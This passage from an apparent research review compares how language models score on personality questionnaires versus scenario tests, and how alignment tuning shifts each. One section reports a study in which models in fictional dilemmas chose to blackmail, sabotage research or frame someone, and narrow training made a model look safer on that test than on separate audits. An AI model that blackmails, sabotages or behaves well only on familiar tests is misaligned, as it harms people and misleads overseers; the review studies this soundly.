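The average correlation between the two formats was .09. An earlier version of the paper reported −.01 because Contreras had averaged the statements without first reversing the scores of those worded in the opposite direction. The correction changed the results for individual traits more than it changed the average.

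Noisy human ratings can't account for all of this. Guardedness, which covers caution and reluctance to engage, had the most reliable ratings, but people didn't rate models that called themselves guarded as more guarded. Contreras also had three language models rate the answers. Their ratings correlated with the human ones at .51, averaged over the five traits, so the answers differed in ways that both groups of raters could detect.

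Some of the Likert scales' high reliability could come from models agreeing with statements regardless of content, as Meyer and colleagues describe. All the statements within each scale count in the same direction, so a model that agreed with everything would score 5 on verbosity, boldness and guardedness and 1 on responsiveness and deference. A model can even raise its boldness score both by saying it states things plainly and by saying it adds reminders that individual situations differ.

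Verbosity's correlation depends heavily on one model, so it may not be a real exception. GPT-5.4 Nano rated itself 3.7 standard deviations less verbose than the average model, and people also rated it the least verbose of the 25. Calculated from the standardised scores that Contreras prints, the correlation is about .35 with this model and .11 without it. Word count is a reasonable check on verbosity because people's ratings tracked it to some extent (.44), and the models' self-ratings barely predicted it (.12).

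Responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and showing enthusiasm, had a different pattern. Self-ratings correlated at .53 with the language models' ratings but only .18 with people's. The difference is just significant (p = .042), but it wouldn't be after correcting for testing five traits. Contreras suggests that training may have given the models a similar standard for what a helpful assistant sounds like.

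Contreras didn't compare the scenario scores with the human ratings. The scenario scores are almost unrelated to the self-ratings, so they could predict the human ratings much better than the self-ratings do, or just as badly. The study gives a reason to distrust rankings from Likert questionnaires, but no evidence that rankings from scenarios are more accurate.

### Models playing assigned characters

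The formats can agree much better when models play a character. In the study of simulated users, scores for the same trait correlated across methods at an average of .73. An assigned character makes agreement easier, so this doesn't conflict with Contreras's result.

Assigning characters widens the differences between respondents and tells the model about the trait that both tests then measure. Suppose that without characters, self-ratings and scenario scores each have a standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of zero. We then assign characters whose trait levels have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the model follows the instruction in both formats. Each score now has a variance of 5² + 15² = 250. The two formats share 15² = 225 of that variance, so they correlate at 225/250, or .90. The model's own tendencies in the two formats are still unrelated, so the .90 shows only that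 it followed the same description twice.

In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested characters on a large scale, mostly with Gemma-3-4b-Instruct, a small Google model. Psychologists wrote 20 scenarios that a police officer might face, each with six reasonable responses, one for each HEXACO trait. A language model then produced variations. The researchers created the characters by combining demographic details, a type of officer (such as "Enforcer" or "Problem Solver") and material from police memoirs.

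Across about four million responses, Yost and colleagues found that the characters shifted the model's choices systematically and that the patterns held when they repeated the test. The trait scores also predicted results on separate tests of truthfulness and emotional intelligence. But the researchers inferred those scores from the scenario choices, not from self-ratings, so a match between the scores and the choices would be partly built in and couldn't show that the two formats agree.

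Their study also mostly compares characters played by one model. If a cautious officer and an aggressive one scored in the expected order in both formats, we would know that the model can portray the difference, but not whether Gemma is more cautious than GPT-5.4 when neither is playing a character.

Even when models are assigned characters, the two formats don't always agree. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' self-ratings with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology, such as decisions under uncertainty and tests of implicit bias. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, assigning a character changed the self-ratings but didn't change behaviour in the way research on people would predict. This may be because a task about uncertain rewards gives fewer clues about how an "outgoing" character should act than a scenario about a party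 does.

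## Does alignment tuning show up in scenarios but not in self-ratings?

Alignment tuning changes the model itself, unlike assigning a character, which changes the model's answers only while the instruction is in the prompt. A questionnaire might not detect the change from tuning. A tuned model could give much kinder advice than its base model and still rate its own kindness about the same. A developer who checked the model with a questionnaire would wrongly conclude that the tuning had very little effect.

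Researchers have compared base and tuned models on both scenarios and self-ratings, but mostly using different models for each. Lee and colleagues made the comparison for scenarios, and *The Personality Illusion* reports a similar one for self-ratings. No published study seems to have given both the BFI and matching scenarios to the same pairs of base and tuned models and compared how much each score changed.

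### What the test needs

For each trait we need four scores: the base model and the tuned model, each on scenarios and on self-ratings. The test for one pair of models is then

DD = (S_tuned − S_base) / s_S − (L_tuned − L_base) / s_L

where S and L are the scenario score and the rescaled self-rating, as before, and s_S and s_L are their standard deviations across base models. Statisticians call this a difference of differences. If DD is positive, tuning raised the scenario score by more than the self-rating. For a trait that tuning lowers, we reverse the sign of both changes first.

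Here is an invented example for agreeableness:

| | Base | Tuned | Change | Standard deviation | Standardised change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario score | 55 | 75 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Self-rating | 60 | 70 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |

The scenario score rose by twice as many points, but DD is 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5 because the self-rating changed more relative to how much base models usually differ. If the base models' self-ratings had a standard deviation of 8 instead of 4, the same 10 points would be 1.25 standard deviations and DD would be +0.75. A reliable answer therefore needs good estimates of both standard deviations, which a handful of base models can't provide.

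DD can also mislead when the two scores move in opposite directions. If tuning lowers openness by one standard deviation in scenarios and raises it by one in self-ratings, DD is −2, even though the tuning shows up in both formats. So we also need to see the two changes separately.

One pair isn't enough either. If tuning affected both formats equally, noise alone would make the DD positive in all four of four pairs one time in 16, and in all five of five pairs one time in 32.

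The base and tuned models also have to be versions of the same model. Lee and colleagues' main comparison doesn't meet this condition, since it is between five tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude, and four small base models. The tuned group scored higher on agreeableness (78.3 against 66.7) and lower on the dark triad (9.3 against 27.0), but GPT-4 differs from a 2-billion-parameter base model in much more than its tuning.

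### Scenario scores before and after tuning

Lee and colleagues also report average changes for matched pairs, and they print separate scores for most of the models involved. The last three columns below follow from those scores, averaged over the three prompt wordings:

| Trait | Reported average change | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | +12.9 | +23.0 | +5.1 | +11.0 |
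| Conscientiousness | +14.9 | +6.0 | +2.4 | +27.1 |
| Extraversion | −14.8 | −7.9 | −13.8 | −11.6 |
| Openness | −7.7 | −8.8 | −17.2 | +5.4 |
| Neuroticism | −4.5 | +5.0 | +14.1 | −7.0 |
| Psychopathy | −26.3 | −26.7 | −6.3 | −20.9 |
| Machiavellianism | −20.0 | −12.8 | −2.5 | −25.2 |
| Narcissism | −23.0 | −22.7 | −5.7 | −31.3 |

The reported averages suggest that tuning makes a model more agreeable and conscientious, less outgoing, and much less likely to recommend manipulative or callous actions. The individual pairs support most of this, but the size of the changes varies widely. Psychopathy scores fell by 27 points in one pair and 6 in another.

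Neuroticism is the exception, because its reported average is a small decrease but the score rose in both Llama pairs. It also rose by 17.4 points between Mistral-7B v0.1 and the tuned v0.2, though the different versions mean these aren't an exact pair. For extraversion, the reported decrease of 14.8 points is larger than in any of these four pairs. The published averages must therefore come from a different selection of scores, perhaps a single prompt wording or other tuned versions, so their general direction is more trustworthy than their exact size.

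How to interpret a drop after tuning also depends on the base model's score. A model that picked options at random would score about 50 on every trait. OLMo-7B's base version scored between 40 and 60 on all eight traits, and Llama-2-7B's scored between 42 and 48 on the dark traits. When such a model drops to 20 on narcissism, tuning may have trained it to choose decent advice, or may only have made its choices depend on the content of the options. Llama-3-8B's base version already scored between 17 and 21 on the dark traits, so its choices seem to have depended on content before tuning, which lowered those scores by only 3 to 6 points.

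Extraversion changed most consistently. It fell in all four pairs, including the two whose base models scored well below 50 on the dark traits. Tuning does appear to make models recommend quieter, more cautious options on TRAIT.

### Which stage of tuning changes the scores

In the chain from Llama2-7B to Tulu2-7B-SFT to Tulu2-7B-DPO, Lee and colleagues attribute nearly all the change to the first stage, which uses example answers, and very little to the second, which uses preference pairs. Their headline figures match the scores from only one of the three prompt wordings, so the table also gives the averages over all three:

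| Trait | Example answers, headline figure | Example answers, three wordings | Preference pairs, three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | +22.9 | +22.8 | −0.6 |
| Conscientiousness | +10.4 | +10.2 | +0.1 |
| Extraversion | −22.9 | −19.8 | −0.3 |
| Neuroticism | −16.5 | −13.7 | +1.8 |
| Openness | −8.2 | −6.0 | −1.3 |
| Psychopathy | −49.8 | −35.4 | −2.8 |
| Machiavellianism | −35.4 | −27.8 | −1.2 |
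| Narcissism | −37.7 | −32.3 | −1.2 |

The headline result for psychopathy is a drop from 56.6 to 6.8. The drop is smaller when scores are averaged over the three wordings, from 48.1 to 12.7. Under the third wording alone, the score drops from 51.2 to 27.2, less than half the headline change. The conclusion about the two stages still holds, because the second stage changed every average by less than 3 points.

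It may not hold for other models. Lee and colleagues also scored Mistral-7B, a version of it fine-tuned on example answers, and Zephyr-7B, which adds preference training. Average neuroticism rose from 18.2 to 23.1 after the fine-tuning and to 40.0 after the preference training. Agreeableness barely changed in the first stage and fell by 6.5 points in the second. So preference training can substantially change scenario scores, and not always in the direction you would expect from "alignment".

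To explain the Tulu results, Lee and colleagues looked at the training data. They fine-tuned a classifier on TRAIT's items to label each text with its most relevant trait and a high or low level of that trait. For each trait, they subtracted the percentage of low examples from the percentage of high ones. In the example answers, the sign of this difference matched the direction of the score change for all eight traits except narcissism. In the preference data, the difference was almost the same for preferred and rejected answers, which fits the small effect of preference tuning.

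The balance of traits in the example answers matches the direction of the score changes better than their size. The answers contained about 31 percentage points more low-openness than high-openness text, but openness fell by only 8 points. Psychopathy fell by 50 points in the same comparison, with an imbalance of about a quarter of a percentage point. Lee and colleagues report a correlation of .79 between the data balance and the average score changes after excluding openness as an outlier. With openness included, the correlation is about .19.

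The classifier also learned from TRAIT what each trait looks like, so it isn't an independent check. On a questionnaire it hadn't seen, it identified the level correctly more than 92% of the time but the trait only about 64% of the time. The composition of the training data probably influences scenario scores, but these figures aren't enough to predict by how much.

### Self-ratings before and after tuning

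Han and colleagues tested six base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B, and their tuned versions. Each model answered the BFI and a questionnaire about self-regulation, which covers self-control and goal-directed behaviour. The researchers ran each combination of three system prompts and three randomness settings three times, so each model answered every statement 27 times.

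Instead of comparing averages directly, they fitted a logistic regression that uses the six trait scores to predict whether a model is a base or a tuned one:

| Trait | Coefficient | p |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +1.48 | < .001 |
| Agreeableness | +0.74 | .041 |
| Neuroticism | −1.20 | .003 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.61 | .089 |
| Extraversion | −0.12 | .739 |

With a coefficient of 1.48, each extra standard deviation of self-rated openness multiplies the odds that a model is tuned by e^1.48, or about 4.4. The paper also describes tuned models as roughly 1.5 standard deviations higher in openness, 0.5 higher in agreeableness and 1 lower in neuroticism. The openness and neuroticism figures are at best rough estimates of the change, because they are close to the coefficients, which measure changes in log odds rather than differences in trait scores.

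The regression also holds the other traits constant. If tuning raises self-rated openness and conscientiousness together, openness may predict tuning so well that the coefficient for conscientiousness is near zero, even though conscientiousness rose. The results for conscientiousness and extraversion therefore don't show that tuning left those self-ratings unchanged. Self-regulation did rise, according to the paper's summary of the results.

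Tuning also made the self-ratings steadier, significantly reducing the spread of scores for every trait except agreeableness. The paper reports an average reduction of 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-regulation, although one caption gives 60% to 66%. The traits also became more closely connected. In tuned models, self-regulation rose with extraversion and fell with neuroticism, as it often does in people, whereas the base models showed no reliable link with either.

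These steady self-ratings didn't predict behaviour well. The 12 tuned models did tasks on risk-taking, implicit bias, honesty about confidence and giving in to the user. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance.

The largest models did somewhat better. The direction was as expected in 64% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, but only Qwen3-235B's figure was clearly above chance. A mismatch with human patterns is also weaker evidence than a mismatch with the same trait in scenarios. Agreeable people may be more likely to give in to social pressure, but a model could rate itself agreeable, give kind advice and still stick to its answer.

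The bigger limitation for the question about tuning is that none of the base models did these tasks. The study shows how tuning changed self-ratings and how tuned models' self-ratings relate to their behaviour, but it can't show whether tuning changed behaviour more than it changed self-ratings.

In the study, assigning models a character affected the two measures differently. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-rated agreeableness, with coefficients of 3.6 to 4.4 across three prompting methods, but the coefficients for giving in to the user ranged from −0.05 to 0.32. A character with strong self-regulation also raised the matching self-rating (2.2 to 2.9) but had no significant effect on risk-taking. If tuning worked like an assigned character, we would expect questionnaires to exaggerate its effects, not miss them.

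### The two halves side by side

Both formats register tuning, but not in the same way for every trait:

| Trait | Scenario scores, Lee and colleagues | Self-ratings, Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Higher | Higher |
| Openness | Lower | Higher |
| Neuroticism | Lower on average, mixed across pairs | Lower |
| Conscientiousness | Higher | No significant effect |
| Extraversion | Lower | No significant effect |
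| Dark triad | Much lower | Not tested |

Conscientiousness and extraversion are the traits most likely to change in scenarios but not in self-ratings. But even for these traits, the comparison is between an average change in scenario scores and a regression coefficient for self-ratings, from mostly different models. The largest scenario changes are in the dark triad, for which Han and colleagues have no self-ratings.

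The disagreement on openness is of a different kind, because tuned models rated themselves as more open but recommended fewer of the high-openness options. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, since an assistant can describe itself as curious and imaginative and still give conventional advice about careers and holidays. But someone who saw only one of the two scores would infer the wrong direction of change for the other.

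Lee and colleagues' comparison of TRAIT with its source questionnaires includes one base model and its tuned version, both from Mistral. But a single pair can't show whether a difference between the formats is typical, and the small models' questionnaire scores in that comparison were often inaccurate. Lee's and Han's teams both tested the Llama-3-8B pair, which allows another partial comparison. Han and colleagues have released their data, so researchers could compare the pair's BFI changes with the TRAIT changes in the table above, although the two teams used different prompts.

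Some newer studies use parts of the design. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports TRAIT tests, in six prompt formats, of base models with different pretraining data, but this concerns the stage before tuning. *More Than Just Style* (2026) reports both questionnaire and situational tests of models trained to prefer either "Feeling" or "Thinking". In one model, 63.0% of questionnaire answers were Feeling answers at the start. Training towards Feeling raised this share to 82.6%, and training towards Thinking lowered it to 39.1%. Prompting had larger effects, giving 93.5% and 8.7% respectively. Questionnaire answers can therefore respond to training that targets a trait, but ordinary alignment tuning has a much less specific aim.

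### The closest existing test

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, come closest to making the missing comparison. They tested four base models (two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and two Qwen models) and their tuned versions. They gave each model the BFI and a questionnaire about ten basic values, and examined its replies to everyday requests.

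The third measure uses 104 real requests, each with five prewritten replies. In one, the user is in a conflict over whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counts as agreeable if people with higher agreeableness scores tended to rate it as more similar (a correlation of at least .30). Song and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would write each reply, then averaged the logarithms of these probabilities for each trait or value.

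This resembles a scenario test, but the model never chooses between options. Each trait's score is also relative to the model's other traits, so a tuned model could assign every reply a lower probability than its base model did and still score higher for agreeableness.

Song and colleagues first looked at agreeableness and two values, benevolence (concern for people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone), which gave 12 comparisons across the four pairs. The questionnaire score rose after tuning in 11 of them, and the average increase over all 12 was 0.88 points. The score based on replies rose in seven and fell in five, with an average change of zero. Self-rated agreeableness rose in all four pairs, by an average of 0.56 on the five-point scale, or 14 points out of 100. On these traits, tuning raised questionnaire scores more consistently than reply scores, which is the opposite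 of the original claim.

The replies did change, though. Song and colleagues described each model's change across the ten values as a pattern of rises and falls, and compared the patterns using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The changes in reply scores were similar across pairs of models, with an average similarity of .78. Within a pair, the change in reply scores was almost unrelated to the change in questionnaire answers, with an average of −.10.

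So tuning seems to affect both measures, but differently. However, the probability of a prewritten reply also depends on its style. If tuning makes models prefer longer, more polite or more structured answers, the probabilities would change in a similar way across models even if their values hadn't changed. The .78 may partly reflect this shared style.

Song and colleagues also checked how tuning affects answers when it's harder to tell what a question measures. They rewrote the values questionnaire to remove obvious clues. For example, "It is important to them to be rich" became a description of someone who wants their bank balance to keep growing. They then measured how much of the variation in a model's answers depended on which value a statement was about:

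| Version of the values questionnaire | Base models | Tuned models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | .417 | .613 | +.196 |
| Fewer clues | .453 | .447 | −.006 |

The difference between the two changes is about .20 and was positive in all four pairs. This is the kind of difference of differences needed to test the original claim, but it compares two versions of a questionnaire instead of a questionnaire and scenarios. It suggests that tuning makes models answer more consistently about a value when the value is easy to recognise. But with only four pairs, the p-value can't be lower than .0625, and the BFI showed no consistent effect of this kind.

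### Base models may not be describing themselves

A change in self-ratings after tuning is hard to interpret if the base model's answers weren't meaningful. After "I see myself as someone who is talkative", a base model could plausibly continue as any of the millions of people whose writing it learned from. Tuning gives the model a particular character to answer as, a helpful assistant. A higher agreeableness score may then mean that the model has gained a stable character, rather than that an existing character has become more agreeable.

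The data are consistent with this. Han and colleagues found more variable self-ratings in base models. Song and colleagues say that base models can't reliably give Likert answers in free text. They therefore used the probabilities of the numbered answers for both the base and tuned versions of each model, and averaged them over both option orders.

To treat both versions equally, Song and colleagues removed the usual chat formatting, so they tested the tuned models in a way that users seldom encounter. On the values questionnaire, the tuned models' scores from this method had correlations of .54 to .98 with their ordinary free-text scores. For the model at .54, the measured change might have been quite different with chat formatting.

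Erratic answers could bias the comparison either way. If they make self-ratings vary more across base models, s_L increases and the standardised change in self-ratings shrinks. Scenarios would then seem more sensitive to tuning, even if the change in points were the same. But if a base model gives the same answer to every statement, its self-ratings sit near the middle on any trait with balanced reverse keying. A tuned model whose answers depend on what the statements say can then show a large change, even if it is no more agreeable than the text its base model would write. Random choices on TRAIT cause the same problem for scenario scores.

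### Tuning may teach the approved answer

Alignment tuning may also change how a model answers scenarios without changing how it behaves elsewhere. If the tuning data contain many requests for advice like those in TRAIT, the model can learn which options people approve of in such questions. Its self-ratings might then stay the same because its behavior changed little overall.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of this kind of narrow improvement, though in a test of dangerous behaviour rather than personality traits. The test uses fictional dilemmas in which a model can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, had a model respond to them, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the unethical option.

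About 10,000 such examples reduced the rate of bad behaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of these examples. But this training didn't reduce misbehaviour on a separate set of automated audits, so the dilemmas alone would have made the model look much safer in general than it was.

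The same could be true of the tuned models' low dark triad scores on TRAIT. Llama-2 and the Tulu models date from 2023, before Lee and colleagues released TRAIT, so their developers can't have trained them on its items. But the developers could have used similar requests for advice, and newer models' training data may include TRAIT itself.

Another result from Kutasov and colleagues points the other way. They also trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and receives thoughtful advice. This worked as well on the blackmail and sabotage dilemmas as training on test-like examples, with about one twenty-eighth of the data, even though the model had to act for itself in those dilemmas. It also gave the best overall result on the audits. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the responses to fit Anthropic's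 written principles, the rate of bad behaviour on the dilemmas was 19%.

Learning to give better advice can therefore change what a model does in other settings, but it doesn't always. Researchers can't tell from the TRAIT scores alone whether the models in Lee and colleagues' comparison changed broadly or only in the advice they give. It would help to give the same base and tuned models a task that doesn't resemble advice, such as the card game or the test of giving in to users. Some base models might struggle to follow the rules, so researchers would first have to check that any difference in results wasn't just due to the tuned models following instructions better.

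## Why the two formats give different scores

Tuning can change the two scores in different ways, but the formats also disagree in several ways within a single finished model. GPT-4 scored 47 points higher for narcissism on the SD-3 than on TRAIT. Taubenfeld and colleagues' 25 models rated themselves low on impulsiveness, yet most gave impulsive advice more than half the time. Contreras's correlation of −.067 compares the order of the models rather than their score levels. An explanation for one disagreement may not fit another, so we need to ask what kind of disagreement each explanation could produce, and how much.

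### Statements that make the trait obvious

The BFI item "has a forgiving nature" is obviously about agreeableness. A model that recognises the trait could choose a suitable level and answer all nine agreeableness items to match. A user's question about a difficult friend doesn't make the trait obvious, so the model has to respond to the details, and its answers may vary much more.

Song and colleagues tested this idea with eight open models of 4 to 235 billion parameters. Each model answered a long and a short version of the BFI and of the values questionnaire. The researchers compared these self-ratings with the probabilities the models gave to the prewritten replies used in the tuning comparison. The models neither wrote nor chose a reply, so the results may not apply to TRAIT.

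They first ranked the traits within each model, to see whether a model's highest trait on one measure was also its highest on the other:

| Measures compared | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Long and short values questionnaires | .74 |
| Long and short BFI | .77 |
| Long values questionnaire and replies | .31 |
| Short values questionnaire and replies | .28 |
| Long BFI and replies | .26 |
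| Short BFI and replies | .11 |

Two questionnaires agree much better with each other than either does with the models' replies to the scenarios. The Big Five figures are rough because each model contributes a ranking of only five traits. On the long BFI, the rank correlations for individual models ranged from −.50 to .90.

The researchers then checked whether items for the same trait got similar scores. On the BFI, the trait an item measured explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers, compared with 9% if the trait labels were random. For the replies, the labels explained no more than random ones would. The replies are still related to the questionnaires, since people whose ratings weren't used to label the replies preferred those that matched their own questionnaire scores.

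Song and colleagues measured how obvious the traits were by showing seven of the models an item and a trait definition and asking whether the item measured that trait. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of true matches a model finds with the share of its claimed matches that are right. The maximum score is 1. The average was .83 for the long BFI and .09 for the replies. Larger models did better on the questionnaires but no better on the replies.

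The most direct test was to rewrite all 84 statements in the two long questionnaires. "Is talkative", for example, became a description of someone who keeps talking after everyone else has run out of things to say. The F1 score for the BFI fell from .85 to .68, and the share of variation that the traits explained fell from 49% to 24%, dropping in all eight models. For the values questionnaire, that share fell less, from 53% to 43%, and dropped in five models. Both rewritten questionnaires also agreed somewhat better with the replies, as expected if obvious wording causes part of the mismatch.

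But the rewriting also changed the statement's meaning. The new version is less flattering, and it is narrower because many talkative people stop when the conversation dies. Narrow statements have less in common with one another, so people's answers to them might also become less consistent. Giving people the rewritten questionnaire would test this. If their answers lost as much structure as the models' did, the result could be explained without recognition of the trait.

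This explanation can account for the gap between TRAIT and BFI scores only if TRAIT's scenarios hide the trait better than the BFI does. The two human raters identified TRAIT's high and low options 97.5% of the time, so the options may be fairly obvious to a model as well.

### Personas on questionnaires and in replies

Song and colleagues also told seven models to answer as a member of a demographic group, such as someone over 80 or someone right-wing. They compared the resulting changes in the models' values with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey, using cosine similarity again:

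| Persona | Long values questionnaire | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Male | .68 | −.59 |
| Female | .06 | .62 |
| Aged 20–39 | .95 | −.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | .89 | .05 |
| Right-wing | .70 | −.69 |
| Left-wing | .86 | .65 |
| Below university level | .53 | −.40 |
| University level | .10 | .35 |
| Average | .60 | −.03 |

On the questionnaire, the models' answers shifted in roughly the right direction for most groups, but by about three times as much as the real groups differ. The models seem to be using what they know about what such people are supposed to say, which they can do when a statement makes the value obvious.

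In the replies, the numbers for men and women are similar in size but opposite in sign, as are those for right and left and for the two levels of education. If the real differences for men and women are mirror images, we would see this whenever both personas changed the probabilities in about the same way. The persona instruction may therefore have made certain kinds of reply more probable in general, without favouring the replies that the group would endorse.

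### Answers that make a good impression

A model may also pick whichever answer makes it look good. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied the number of questions in each prompt. When they increased it from one to 20, GPT-4's agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. All five traits moved in the socially desirable direction, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations.

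Salecha and colleagues think models use the extra questions to recognize that they are taking a personality test. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Even when GPT-4 saw only one question, telling it that it was taking a Big Five test had about the same effect as asking five questions at once.

To check whether GPT-4 was simply agreeing more, the same researchers reversed every statement, so that agreeing would lower a score such as extraversion. If agreement were the only cause, scores on the four desirable traits should have moved in the unflattering direction. They still moved in the flattering direction, but by 0.37 points, compared with 0.76 when all the statements were positively worded. If the tendency to agree and the tendency to give answers that make a good impression simply add up, the latter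 accounts for about 0.57 points, halfway between the two shifts.

These models are old, but newer ones also describe themselves favourably. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 averages 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism on the BFI, compared with 3.55 and 3.04 for people. Extraversion is the exception, at 3.10 for GPT-5 and 3.18 for people. In the same study, GPT-3.5 scores 4.24 for agreeableness, or 81 on the 0–100 scale, whereas all of its self-ratings in Lee and colleagues' comparison were between 47 and 68. The prompt and the model version can evidently change a self-rating by as much as some of the gaps between the two formats.

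Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested the same statements in two formats. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each played 50 characters with known Big Five levels. They rated 60 statements on a Likert scale, then saw the same statements in pairs and said which described them better. The statements in a pair measured different traits but were almost equally desirable, so neither choice was much more flattering. The models completed both formats twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression.

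The second instruction produced a significant flattering shift in all 45 combinations of model and trait with the Likert scale, but in only four with the matched pairs. The scores from the pairs still reflected the characters' assigned trait levels, though usually less accurately than the Likert scores did. The drop from 45 to four may exaggerate the improvement, because Okada and colleagues measured each shift relative to its spread, and 30 paired choices give noisier scores than 60 ratings. They also told the models to create a good impression, so the study measures how far each format can be distorted, not how much distortion there is by default.

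Scenario tests also have options, but their writers don't usually make them equally desirable. For example, the disagreeable options in TRAIT's agreeableness items are often curt. Popa and colleagues confirmed that a model's choices in TRAIT depend on who seems to be judging it. In their job setting, all seven models chose fewer psychopathic options when looking good would help. When the researchers openly asked for a ruthless profile instead, most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points. GPT-4.1 often resisted, giving no usable answer to between 37% and 61% of the items, mainly in the court setting.

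So scenarios are open to the same distortion as questionnaires. We can't tell which format is more susceptible, because Popa and colleagues didn't give the models a questionnaire. If the SD-3 and TRAIT scores shifted by the same amount under the same job description, a tendency to give flattering answers would be a poor explanation for the difference between them.

The directions of the gaps are a bigger problem for this explanation. If models mainly gave flattering answers on questionnaires, their self-ratings should look better than their scenario scores. But in Lee and colleagues' comparison, all six models looked better in the scenarios on agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism, narcissism and psychopathy. Taubenfeld and colleagues' result for impulsiveness does fit the explanation, since the models rated themselves as less impulsive than their advice was. Flattering answers could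 also make rankings less reliable by pushing all the models towards the same score, which would leave little real difference between them to measure.

### Agreement with any statement

Some models tend to agree whatever the statement says. Sühr and colleagues measured this with a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. After reversing the scores that needed reversing, they subtracted a respondent's average on the reverse-keyed items from its average on the ordinary ones:

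agree bias = average of ordinary items − average of reverse-keyed items

A respondent who answers consistently scores about zero, while one who answers 4 to everything scores 4 − 2 = 2. The average for about a million people was close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was unusually high but within the human range, above 89% of people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5, three quarters of the score for answering 4 to everything.

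Sühr and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models tend to agree with questionnaire statements, if people prefer models that agree with them. A multiple-choice scenario offers no statement to agree with. The nearest equivalent is a preference for one answer letter, which TRAIT reduces by running each item with its options in two orders. A tendency to agree should therefore distort the self-rating much more than the scenario score.

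We can estimate by how much. If a model leans towards agreement by b points on every item, its ordinary items go up by b and its reverse-keyed items go down by b, so the agree bias is 2b. This makes b about 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for GPT-3.5. The score then rises by (1 − 2p)b, as in Meyer and colleagues' model, where p is the share of reverse-keyed statements. The table converts this to the 0–100 scale and compares it with the gaps between the SD-3 and TRAIT:

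| Trait | Predicted rise, GPT-4 | Actual gap, GPT-4 | Predicted rise, GPT-3.5 | Actual gap, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 7.5 | 10 | 19 | 45 |
| Psychopathy | 4 | 8 | 10 | 41 |
| Narcissism | 2.5 | 47 | 6 | over 40 |

A tendency to agree with statements could explain most of GPT-4's gap on Machiavellianism, about half of its gap on psychopathy, and almost none of its gap on narcissism. For GPT-3.5, it would leave much of the gap unexplained on every trait. These are rough estimates, since the two teams used different questionnaires and probably different versions of the models, and a model may agree more readily with some statements than with others.

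If a tendency to agree with statements were the main reason the two formats rank models differently, questionnaires with equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-keyed statements should rank models in nearly the same order as scenarios do. About half of Contreras's statements were reverse-keyed, but the average correlation with the scenarios was still −.067.

### Answers that depend on the situation

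To rate a Likert statement, a model has to summarize its behavior across situations, whereas a scenario describes a single situation. If models react mainly to the details of the situation, their responses to a few scenarios will be poor evidence of any general tendency.

In Lee and colleagues' check of eight models, the answers to the five TRAIT scenarios from one description mostly split two against three for agreeableness and extraversion, but mostly agreed for narcissism. It would be easy to conclude that models are consistent about narcissism and erratic about extraversion. But a model that almost never picks the narcissistic option will usually give five low answers in a row, even if the scenarios have nothing in common. If it picks the high-trait option at a rate p and every scenario is independent, it will split two against three in 10p²(1 − p)² of cases. The table uses this approach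 with the average rates from Lee and colleagues' six-model comparison:

| | All five the same | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, reported | 13.9% | 32.9% | 53.1% |
| Extraversion, independent choices at 40% | 8.8% | 33.6% | 57.6% |
| Narcissism, reported | 61.2% | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| Narcissism, independent choices at 14% | 47.0% | 38.5% | 14.5% |
| Agreeableness, reported | 11.7% | 36.4% | 51.9% |
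| Agreeableness, independent choices at 76% | 25.4% | 41.3% | 33.3% |

In the reported extraversion results, two scenarios from the same description got the same kind of answer about 55% of the time, compared with the 52% we would expect from unrelated scenarios. So we can predict very little about a model's advice on sociable hobbies in one situation from its advice in another. Narcissism answers are more consistent than chance, though some of that consistency probably comes from pooling models that give narcissistic answers at different overall rates.

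The agreeableness figures are puzzling. For half the descriptions to split so evenly, the models would have to choose the agreeable option between 35% and 65% of the time, well below the 76% average in the six-model comparison. The eight models may have been less agreeable than those six, or the paper may give the figure for the wrong trait.

Models' responses to scenarios depend on the situation, which can explain a lot of the disagreement about individual statements. If five scenarios from one description have so little in common, their average is mostly noise, and even a perfectly accurate rating of the matching statement would correlate weakly with it. This dependence could also lower the correlations in Contreras's study, which had only five scenarios per trait.

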